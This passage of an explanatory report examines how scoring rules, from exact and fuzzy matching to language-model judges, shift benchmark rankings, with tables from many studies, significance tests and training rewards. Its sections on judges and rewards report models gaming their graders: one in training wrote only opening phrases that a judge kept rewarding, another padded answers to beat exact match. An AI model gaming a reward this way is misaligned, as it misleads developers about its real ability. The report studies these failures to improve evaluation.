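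Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at all three steps:

| Step | What the old scorer got wrong |
|---|---|
| Finding the answer | It found nothing in "So it's 1/9", because the fixed sentence was missing |
| Reading the answer | It couldn't interpret intervals, matrices or "100%" |
| Comparing the answers | It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "*k* = 1" and 1 |

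In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this scorer with a program called Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The average model gained 61 correct problems, or 4.66 points. In algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, the average gain was 8.27 points.

The gains varied widely between models. Qwen models more than doubled their scores. DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put the final answer in a box, which the old scorer couldn't parse. A few models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen.

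The overall ranking changed less at the top, because mathematics was only one of several tasks. The first four models kept their places, but many further down rose by 200 places or more.

Math-Verify still gives no partial credit for a nearly correct number, so these reversals came entirely from which answers the scorers counted as the same. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, that choice affected rankings more than many real differences in ability did.

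Whether the old ranking was wrong depends partly on what it was meant to measure. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap in mathematics scores between the base version of a Qwen model and the version trained to follow instructions. The leaderboard's staff replied that the instruction-trained version didn't follow the answer format shown in the prompt. That is a real failing when another program has to read the model's output, but it has little to do with mathematics, the subject named in the column heading.

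The new scorer may sometimes be too lenient. For example, 0.333333 arguably shouldn't count as correct when a problem asks for an exact fraction. Hugging Face gives examples of right answers that the old scorer rejected, but doesn't say how many of the newly accepted answers a person checked.

### Product attributes under two rules

Data extraction offers a more direct test, because researchers can rescore the same short outputs under a strict rule and a loose one. In June 2026, Dwivedi and Soni did this with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for the brand, color, size and material of 200 products, using four different prompts, for a total of 6,400 predictions. Their exact match ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces. Their fuzzy match accepts an answer if it is at least 80% similar to the gold answer or to part of it.

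| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, exact | Gemini, exact | GPT-4o-mini, fuzzy | Gemini, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| With three examples | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.639 |
| With a formal schema | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| With definitions | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Mean | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.617 | 0.622 |

Gemini has the higher mean score under both rules. Fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 12.1 points and Gemini's by 10.9. That 1.2-point difference was too small to overcome Gemini's 1.7-point lead.

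The models swap places with two of the four prompts, but these swaps aren't meaningful because the gaps are 0.3 points or less and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

Nearly all of Gemini's exact-match lead comes from the row with three examples. Adding the examples to the basic prompt raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points under exact match but only 2.1 under fuzzy matching, so about two-thirds of the exact-match improvement seems to have come from learning how the benchmark's answers are worded. Few-shot InstructGPT probably benefited in the same way.

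Dwivedi and Soni conclude more broadly that the evaluation method "dominates" the choice of model. They put the effect of the scorer at about five times the effect of the model in the abstract, but at about 23 times in the body of the paper. Their figures match the larger ratio (0.121 ÷ 0.0053 ≈ 22.8).

Even the correct ratio depends on which scores are used. The gap between the models is 0.0053 under fuzzy matching but 0.017 under exact match, which lowers the ratio to about 7. The effect of the prompt changes even more. Dwivedi and Soni, again using fuzzy scores, put the scorer's effect at five times the prompt's. With Gemini's exact-match scores, the scorer's effect is only about twice as large as the prompt's.

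The two models chosen were also inexpensive and similar in ability, so the gap between them was likely to be small. A scorer that raised every model by 12 points would produce an equally large ratio without changing any rankings.

Their other main claim concerns the 23.2% of exact-match failures that passed fuzzy matching, which they call the benchmark's "ground truth noise rate". They read 50 of these 737 outputs and judged all 50 correct. That is encouraging, but they call the 50 "representative" without saying whether they chose them at random, and only the fuzzy matcher checked the other 687.

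Some of the paper's examples are debatable. The scorer accepts "Purple and silver" when the gold answer is "Purple", and "Mesh and synthetic" when it is "Mesh". Whether these answers are correct depends on the product, so string similarity can't determine it.

The name "noise rate" is also misleading. The figure is a share of two models' failed predictions, whereas a noise rate would normally be the share of gold answers that are wrong or incomplete. One gold answer can appear in the figure up to eight times, once for each model and prompt, and a different pair of models would give a different rate for the same benchmark.

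### Eight models on power-grid reports

In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (September 2026), Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues tested a larger set of eight models on 80 French reports of electricity grid incidents. Part of the task was to find and classify each thing a report mentions, such as a substation, a voltage or a date. Strict matching requires the right type and exactly the right stretch of text. Partial matching accepts a large overlap with the right stretch.

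| Model | Partial F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Mistral-Small leads under both scoring rules. Gemma and GPT-OSS swap second and third place, and the other 26 untied pairs keep their order, so Kendall's τ-b is 0.91.

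Under the strict rule, Gemma lost nine points and GPT-OSS lost six, so Gemma's one-point lead became a two-point lead for GPT-OSS. Mistral-Small also lost nine, but it stayed ahead of both because it had started seven points above Gemma. Belfadel and colleagues give no margins of error, and with only 80 reports, neither Gemma's lead nor GPT-OSS's is reliable.

Another of their experiments is more useful for choosing between Gemma and GPT-OSS. Adding a description of each type of thing to the prompt raised Gemma's strict F1 from 0.42 to 0.57, a gain more than seven times the gap between the two models.

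An even steadier result comes from Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*. Their task gives a model two accounts of the same event and asks for the statements that agree, the statements that conflict, and those that appear only in the first account or only in the second. A statement counts as found if its word overlap with a gold statement reaches a threshold, normally 0.60. They also rescored two models at 0.75 and 0.90. The table gives the lead of a specially trained Qwen-3-8B over Gemma-4-31B, a model about four times its size, in F1 points:

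| Statements | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| In conflict | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Only in the first account | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Only in the second account | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Both models' scores fell by about three to six points as the rule became stricter, but neither model overtook the other on any task. The instructions required the models to copy statements word for word, so most of the right answers were already nearly identical to the gold text, which probably explains why the ranking held. The choice of scorer matters less when a benchmark controls the form of the answer.

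### A matching rule for each field

Controlling the form is harder when one document contains many kinds of information. *ExtractBench*, the benchmark for extracting data from PDF files, handles this by attaching a rule to each field in the list that a model has to fill in. For a loan agreement, the rules might look like this:

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agreement number | Exact match |
| Amount of the loan | Within 0.1% of the gold amount |
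| Name of the borrower | Same meaning, so "ABC Corp" matches "ABC Corporation" |
| List of conditions | A language model pairs the items, then each field within an item follows its own rule |

The scorer also distinguishes fields the model left out from fields it filled with invented information. These errors damage a company's records in different ways.

Someone has to decide in advance how each field can vary, much as building BenchIE's fact synsets required deciding which words were optional.

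*ExtractBench* doesn't compare these rules with a single rule applied to the same outputs, so it can't show whether they change a ranking. It does show a reversal from another source, namely the treatment of outputs that the scorer cannot read. Its designers tested six models that were current in early 2026 on 35 documents:

| Model | Readable outputs | Fields correct, all documents | Fields correct, readable outputs only |
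|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 6.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 5.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 5.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 4.0% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 3.3% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 2.5% | 65.0% |

GPT-5 ranks fourth if the scorer counts an unreadable output as a failure on every field, and first if the scorer ignores such outputs. Switching between these two rules changes the order of four of the 15 pairs of models.

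Neither column accurately measures how well a model extracts data. The last column overstates GPT-5's performance because its readable outputs came mainly from the loan agreements, which were the easiest documents. The middle column understates performance. Of the 103 unreadable outputs, 31 failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, and the model lost credit for every field in each of those documents. Another 20 came from the two Claude models, which scored zero on all ten loan agreements because their provider's system rejected PDF files of more than 100 pages.

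## Does a language model acting as judge settle the matter?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores outputs by their meaning instead of their wording. Recent judges' scores usually agree with people's, but the scores depend on which model is used and how its instructions define a match.

### How a judge scores an answer

The procedure usually has three steps:

1. A program finds the answer in the system's output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tests judges for weaknesses, the program takes the contents of the last answer box or, if there is no box, the last 1,000 characters.
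2. The program puts the question, the gold answer and the system's answer into a fixed prompt and sends it to the judge.
3. The judge returns a verdict. The system's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts.

Most judges give a yes-or-no verdict, but the judge template for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has a third verdict for outputs that don't attempt an answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model with this template and rewarding only correct answers, so declining to answer earned no more than a wrong guess.

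Chandak and colleagues use the term "answer matching" for judging a response against a gold answer, as opposed to asking a model to decide on its own whether the response is correct. Matching is usually easier because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. One of their questions asks for the total change in entropy when a gas doubles its volume under ideal conditions. The gold answer is 0, but Gemma 3 27B worked through four steps and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge with the gold answer only has to compare the two numbers, while a judge without it would have to notice that the model had left out the gas's surroundings.

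Sets of triples must be aligned before a language model can judge them. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, a September 2025 study of web pages with tables and lists, the scorer counts the character edits between every extracted triple and every gold triple, then finds the best overall one-to-one pairing. The judge decides whether the triples in each pair mean the same thing, and the scorer calculates precision and recall from the accepted pairs. String similarity therefore still determines which triples the judge compares.

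### How often judges agree with people

A simple agreement rate can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

- π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person each accept half of the answers, they would agree half the time by chance, so 95% agreement gives a π of 0.90. If each accepts 90% of the answers, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 95% gives a π of only 0.72.

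They first tested graders on one model's answers to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark:

| Grader | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the gold answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the test | 0.26 |

Having the gold answer mattered far more than model size, since DeepSeek-V3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen model. But the test treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, the program that Hugging Face used to rescore its leaderboard, as correct, so it could show that a judge can reproduce a good rule-based scorer's verdicts but not that it can improve on them.

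The more relevant test used answers in ordinary language. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When given the gold answer, the better judge models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Without it, more than 80% of the errors two leading models made as judges were wrong answers marked correct.

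These results cover only questions that the graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, with much less law, history and psychology than before. A judge would probably do worse on the excluded questions, because a correct answer might differ in meaning from the gold answer.

The study of web pages used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. It agreed with people on more than 99% of 150 answers to questions and on 95% of 150 pairs of triples. With so small a sample, the true rate for triples could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The rate for answers may also overstate how good the judge is. Models answered up to 95% of questions about the simpler pages correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done well on those.

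### When a judge's mistakes change a ranking

A judge can make many mistakes without changing a ranking. Suppose a system is right on a share *a* of questions, and the judge accepts a share *f* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of its right ones:

- judged score = *a* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *m* of right ones. If *f* and *m* are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a more accurate system always gets a higher score. For example, with *f* at 0.10 and *m* at 0.05, systems that are right 70% and 60% of the time score 69.5% and 61%.

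The order can change if the judge treats the systems differently. Suppose the weaker system writes long, confident answers, and the judge accepts 40% of its wrong ones. Its score rises to 73%, which puts it ahead. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that less capable judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long.

Chandak and colleagues found that replacing multiple choice with answer matching changed the ranking of 17 models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. However, the task also changed because the models no longer saw the options, so the new ranking can't be attributed to the judge alone.

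The study of web pages comes closer to comparing a judge with a string rule. It scored the same output by edit distance and by judged F1. These are the results for whole pages from unfamiliar websites, after a program had removed some of the clutter:

| System | Edit-distance score | Judged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 39.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.7 | 24.5 |
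| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 28.3 |

Five of the six pairs swap places, and GPT-4o goes from last to first. But the edit-distance score compares the whole output with the whole gold list as one string, so it depends on the order of the triples as well as their wording. That may have helped the fine-tuned Llama, which was trained on lists in the gold format. On simpler pages from unfamiliar websites, the top four systems had the same order under both scorers.

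### Is a higher score a sign of leniency?

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, applied three scorers to the same answers. Fifteen models answered 1,298 questions about data from online services, such as hotel listings and company filings. The scorers were:

- Exact match, which ignored differences in capitals, spacing, list order and rounding.
- Containment, which also accepted any answer with the gold answer somewhere inside it.
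- A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions to allow paraphrases.

Exact match was the strictest scorer, and the judge was often the most lenient. Kate and colleagues give each model's numerical score only for exact match and show results from the other two scorers in a chart, so small changes in rank are hard to establish.

The exact-match scores do suggest that exact match underrated some models. Each model answered the questions in two ways, either directly or by writing a program that found the answer. These are the scores on questions that only required finding a value in the data:

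| Model | Direct answer | Answer from a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.948 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.376 | 0.807 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.309 | 0.783 |

The last two models could write a working program for more than three-quarters of these questions, so they could probably read the value directly more often than their scores suggest. Wordy answers were part of the problem. On about 500 questions, the gold answers averaged 6 characters, while those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 1,044. In one case it correctly answered "20", then kept reasoning for several paragraphs. A good judge would accept that answer, so the model could deserve a much higher score from the judge.

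Kate and colleagues write that their judge has "a high false positive rate", meaning that it often accepts wrong answers, but they don't report the rate. To measure it, people would have to check a sample of the answers the judge accepted. The judge's higher scores aren't enough to establish the rate, because accepting correct paraphrases also raises scores.

Their claim is plausible, though, because the judge was given the gold answer and the model's answer but not the question. One question is where a particular flight from Munich lands. It lands in Helsinki, and a connecting flight continues to Stockholm. The gold answer is "HEL", for Helsinki, but a model answered "ARN", for Stockholm. Any of the three scorers should reject that. If the model had written "It stops at HEL and arrives at ARN", containment would have accepted it, and a judge without the question might have too.

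### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* with ten responses that were blank, contained only punctuation, or consisted of a stock phrase that might introduce a solution. The judges saw the question and the gold answer, and should have rejected every one of these responses.

The test included general language models and trained verifiers, which are models that researchers have fine-tuned specifically to check answers against a gold answer. The table shows how often some of them accepted the empty responses on a set of questions from many subjects:

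| Judge | Type | Average of ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | General | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained verifier | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | General | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier | Trained verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | General | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained verifier | 0.1% | 0.5% |

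Trained verifiers usually did better, but General-Verifier accepted a blank answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. Larger models weren't necessarily more reliable, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9% of the blank answers in this test.

Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding 20,000 examples to the 160,000 used to train Multi-sub RM. Each example had a question, a gold answer, a response and a verdict. In the added examples, the response was only the opening sentence of a solution and the verdict was no. The new verifier accepted almost no empty responses and still judged ordinary answers well. On 500 of them, its agreement with people was 0.90 by Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

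Empty answers can affect a ranking if some systems produce more of them than others. If a judge accepts half of all blank answers, a system that leaves 10% of questions blank gains 5 unearned points. The danger is greater when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model. Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept rewarding. In November 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* was still testing judges, including a small trained verifier, for accepting bare symbols and repeated phrases.

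Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt made judges much less likely to accept empty answers. But as the flight example suggests, a judge that can't see the question may not know which part of a longer answer matters. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help.

### What happens when another model judges

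Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade the same answers in *IDP-Bench*, which tests whether models notice when sharing one person's information would expose someone else's. Eight models answered nine questions about each of 97 scenarios, with each question phrased five ways.

| Model | Qwen2.5 72B as judge | Llama 3.1 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5 | 83.3 |
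| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| Average | 73.8 | 74.8 |

The choice of judge made little difference here. Only three of the 27 untied pairs of models changed order, all among the top four, which scored within about a point of each other under either judge.

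The other scores show little evidence of favoritism, even though each judge ranks a model from its own family first. Switching from the Qwen judge to the Llama judge raised the two Llama models by an average of 1.2 points and the six Qwen models by 1.0, and the 7B Qwen model gained the most. Chandak and colleagues also found no sign that judges given a gold answer preferred their own family. When they compared three judges, a few models changed places, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

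The two judges in *IDP-Bench* gave different verdicts on about 4% of all answers, but the rate varied by question. They almost never disagreed about who was sending the information, while they disagreed on 13.4% of answers about what the information would reveal about other people. That question has no short, fixed answer, so the judges had to decide how much detail was enough.

This probably explains the gain for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen judge marked 47% of the model's answers to that question as partial matches, while the Llama judge marked 23%. If the Llama judge accepted the remaining answers as fully correct, this one question would account for about 2.6 of the 2.9 points. But agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right, since two language models can make the same mistake.

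### Strictness moves into the instructions

A judge is most useful where correct answers vary in wording but agree in meaning, and where it has both the question and a reliable gold answer. It has less to offer where the form of the answer is fixed, as with the identifiers in *ExtractBench*. Even in the best case, someone still has to decide how close is close enough, and that decision goes into the prompt:

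- Chandak and colleagues require the answer to cover everything in the gold answer. It may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog", and numbers must be within 1%.
- Kate and colleagues tell the judge that the match need not be exact and that it should allow paraphrases.
- Hussain and colleagues accept the same meaning for most questions, including a person's role in place of a name, but require an exact match for the type of information.

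These instructions can lead to different verdicts on the same answer. In one *IDP-Bench* scenario, a social worker wants to post photos of clients. The gold answer is that this would reveal the clients' identities and their association with social services. Llama 3.1 70B's answer included their faces, identities, experiences and plans, but not social services, and the judge accepted it. A judge following the rule that an answer must cover everything in the gold answer should probably reject it. The better verdict depends on whether the link to social services is an essential part of the answer.

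The 1% rule for numbers has the same problem. It works well for most measurements, but a judge that applied it literally to dates would accept 1975 when the gold answer is 1990, since the two differ by less than 1%. It would also reject 0.001 when the gold answer is 0, because the formula then gives any nonzero answer an error of 200%. BenchIE's annotators could decide which differences to allow for each fact, while a single instruction to a judge applies to every answer in the benchmark.

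## How far can a reported gain be trusted?

A new system may be no better than older ones even when its developers report a higher score, as they usually do. The gain might appear under only one scorer, depend on which questions were in the test, or come from tuning the system to the scorer.

All three doubts apply to OpenIE6. Kolluru and colleagues write that the version without splitting beats all previous systems on every metric. It beat them under three of the four scorers but trailed ClausIE and OpenIE5 under the fourth, OIE2016's. Under CaRB's scorer, it led IMoJIE by only 0.5 points on the test sentences, and the two tied at 55.2 on the validation sentences, a separate set that developers use to choose a system's settings. Kolluru and colleagues chose OpenIE6's settings by CaRB F1, so CaRB was not a neutral test.

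### Testing whether a gain is chance

A test set is a sample of possible questions, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. When two systems answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of two fictional models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 math questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0. But the models tend to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.5, which reduces that standard error to 0.7. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point lead is then about 1.2 to 3.8 points.

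A permutation test does the same job without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose two systems answer eight questions:

| | A, token-level F1 | B, token-level F1 | A, exact match | B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six questions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two questions | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.575 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the systems were equally good, either score on each question would be equally likely to belong to A. The test therefore goes through all 256 (2 to the power 8) ways of swapping the scores and counts how often the gap between the means is at least as large as the real one, 0.325. That happens only when all six of the 0.50 differences favor the same system. They could favor either system, and the other two questions can be arranged in four ways, which makes 8 combinations. The p-value is 8/256, or about 0.03.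 Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant, so A is significantly better under token-level scoring.

B leads under exact match, but the systems differ on only two questions. Half of all combinations of swapped scores give a gap at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.5. A's lead under token-level scoring is statistically significant, but it might not mean that A answers better, because all six of its half-credit answers could be wrong, like "New Zealand" for "New York".

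A significant result means only that the gap in that score would probably persist on similar questions. The score may still not measure quality, and another score may show no gap. Partial credit can make a gap easier to detect. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when each is either 0 or 1, so fractional scores usually have a smaller standard error.

With hundreds of questions, there are too many combinations to try them all, so a program tries a random selection. Slides from the research group TALEP (2021) give the p-value as (*r* + 1) ÷ (*R* + 1), where *R* is the number of random combinations and *r* is the number with a gap at least as large as the real one. If 24 of 999 combinations have such a gap, the p-value is 0.025. For an F1 that pools counts from the whole test set, the slides recommend storing each item's counts so the program can swap them and recalculate F1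 each time.

In the paired bootstrap, a common alternative, the researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats, and scores both systems on it. After thousands of draws, the researcher checks how often the leader's advantage disappears.

### What the tests leave out

Both methods treat the items as independent, but several triples usually come from one sentence, so a program should swap or redraw whole sentences rather than individual triples. Miller found that accounting for similar grouping in DROP, which has many questions about each passage, raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

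Error bars can also be too small, especially on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual formula underestimates them when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. WiRe57 has 57 sentences. Larger evaluations may have the same problem for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

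These tests also don't account for random variation between training runs. *Statistical significance testing* (bricksdont, 2020) compared two translation systems that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. One system was better in a paired bootstrap test, with a p-value of 0.03. That result may well have been correct for those two systems, but it would not be evidence that a new training method works better.

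The choice of metric affects significance tests on real data, as it does in the eight-question example. *What's in a p-value in NLP?* (Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues, 2014) compared two programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On a set of online reviews, the programs differed significantly in the share of words they labelled correctly (p = 0.002) but not in the share of sentences with every word correct (p = 0.059), which is a form of all-or-nothing scoring.

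The difference in word accuracy was significant for three of ten sets of texts. A researcher who chose among three metrics after seeing the results could report a significant difference for nine. Even when two systems are equally good, a free choice between two independent metrics raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to 9.75%.

### How a scorer shapes a system

Developers typically train several versions of a system and keep the one with the best score. The settings that Kolluru and colleagues varied for OpenIE6 included the learning rate and the weights of several training penalties. One penalty discourages the system from leaving out nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The others control how it distributes the main verbs among its triples. The paper gives test scores for four versions under two scorers:

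| Penalties used in training | CaRB F1 | WiRe57 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 34.9 |
| Omitted words only | 49.6 | 36.7 |
| Verbs only | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Both | 54.0 | 36.8 |

Adding only the penalty for omitted words lowers the score under CaRB's scorer and raises it under WiRe57's, so a developer choosing between the first two versions would pick a different one depending on the scorer. But the version with all the penalties scores best under both, so the choice of scorer didn't affect the final system. Kolluru and colleagues also kept the component that splits conjunctions, even though it lowered CaRB F1.

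Gashteovski and colleagues think neural extractors overfit to CaRB because developers trained and validated them on similar extractions. The researchers inferred this from the scores and didn't test it directly. OpenIE6 was trained on about 190,000 triples that an older extractor, OpenIE 4, had produced from Wikipedia sentences, so its training data wasn't made to suit CaRB. It may produce long triples for reasons unrelated to CaRB, even though CaRB rewards them.

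The results for CompactIE, which learned from shorter triples, suggest that training data affects the style of a system's triples, but they don't show that developers adapted their systems to the benchmark. A better test of this would be to keep the design and training set the same, choose the settings once by CaRB and once by BenchIE, and measure how much the two resulting systems differ.

### When the scorer is the training reward

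A scorer has more direct influence in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a grade, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Developers often train search agents, which are language models that look up information before answering, with the same metrics that benchmarks use. For example, *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses token-level F1 as its main reward.

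Rewards for information extraction can require exact matches and still give partial credit. In *Agents-K1* (2026), each triple must match exactly, apart from capitals and surrounding spaces, but the list of triples is scored by F1, so a partly correct list earns partial credit. F1 makes up 70% of the reward and correct formatting the other 30%, so a correctly formatted list of false triples earns 0.3.

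It would be natural to expect that training on a metric gives the best score on that metric. Two controlled studies from 2026 found otherwise. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, and Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained one with 0.8 billion. Both tested their models on seven question-answering benchmarks:

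| Model and reward | Exact match | Token-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B, F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B, F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 0.8B, exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 |
| 0.8B, F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 |
| 0.8B, F1 with credit for format | 0.307 | 0.389 |

The larger model got a lower F1 when trained on F1 than when trained on exact match. Xu and colleagues found that it answered less and less often during training, because no answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever it failed to search or to answer solved the problem.

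The smaller model got fewer exact matches when trained on exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that it was right so rarely that all five attempts at a question often scored zero, which left nothing to learn from. They didn't record the data needed to confirm this. The model trained on exact match also left 22.8% of its answers to the multi-step questions unfinished, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on plain F1.

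So a reward can greatly change a model's behavior without simply raising the matching score. In both studies, the main result holds under both scorers, which makes it more credible than a gain under only one. The reward may also affect the style of answers. Early in training, the 7B model's answers averaged 2.85 tokens with the F1 reward and 2.42 with the exact-match reward.

The result for the smaller model is uncertain. The exact-match reward came last with all three random seeds. If the three rewards were equally good, this would happen one time in 27 for a reward named in advance, or one time in nine for any of the three. Jayadas and colleagues also saved many versions of each model during training and chose the best one using the same questions they used for the final scores. This inflates every score, perhaps by different amounts. They consider only one of the three gaps, 6.9 points,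 clearly larger than this effect.

The training records also show why a rising reward is poor evidence of improvement. With one seed, the reward that gave credit for format reached the highest value of the three, 0.358, but the model trained on it had the lowest peak exact-match rate in training, 20.5%.

Earlier studies also disagree about which reward works best. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports average gains of up to 52.6% from using F1 instead of exact match. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched to F1 because, with an exact-match reward, the model wrote very long answers to improve its chances of including the right one. A true exact-match rule would give such answers no reward, so the rule used was probably less strict.

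A reported gain may still depend on the scoring method when a language model judge replaces token-level F1. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that F1 gives 0.67 to "June 16, 1909" when the right date is June 16, 1911, and 0 to "56,000" when the gold answer is "56000". Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reward instead and got much better results. However, a closely related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the final test, and the two agree on 97.6% of answers, so some of the gain could come from learning what these judges accept. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, so this probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

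### Six checks

Most of the failures in open information extraction and on the leaderboards would have been easy to find with a few routine checks:

| Check | A failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Run a trivial baseline | Munchkin outscored real extractors on OIE2016 |
| Report a strict and a lenient score, with their rank correlation | MinIE fell from first to third on WiRe57 under exact match |
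| Publish the raw outputs | Correct DROP answers lost credit because of the text after them |
| Inspect a sample of mismatches by hand | BenchIE rejected valid extractions from 26 of 50 sentences |
| Fix and name the scorer's version | OIE2016's released code used a different rule from its paper |
| State the intended use | MinIE and ClausIE tied on BenchIE, but MinIE was far better at filling a knowledge base |

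Researchers should save outputs before any program shortens them, since missing text can't be rescored. They should also report the size of the score gaps alongside the rank correlation, which doesn't reflect it.

The sample for hand inspection should be random and should include answers that the scorer accepted. Checking only rejected answers can reveal correct answers that were denied credit, but not wrong answers that received it. Even if someone checks 50 answers and finds no scoring errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

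### Published guidance and objections

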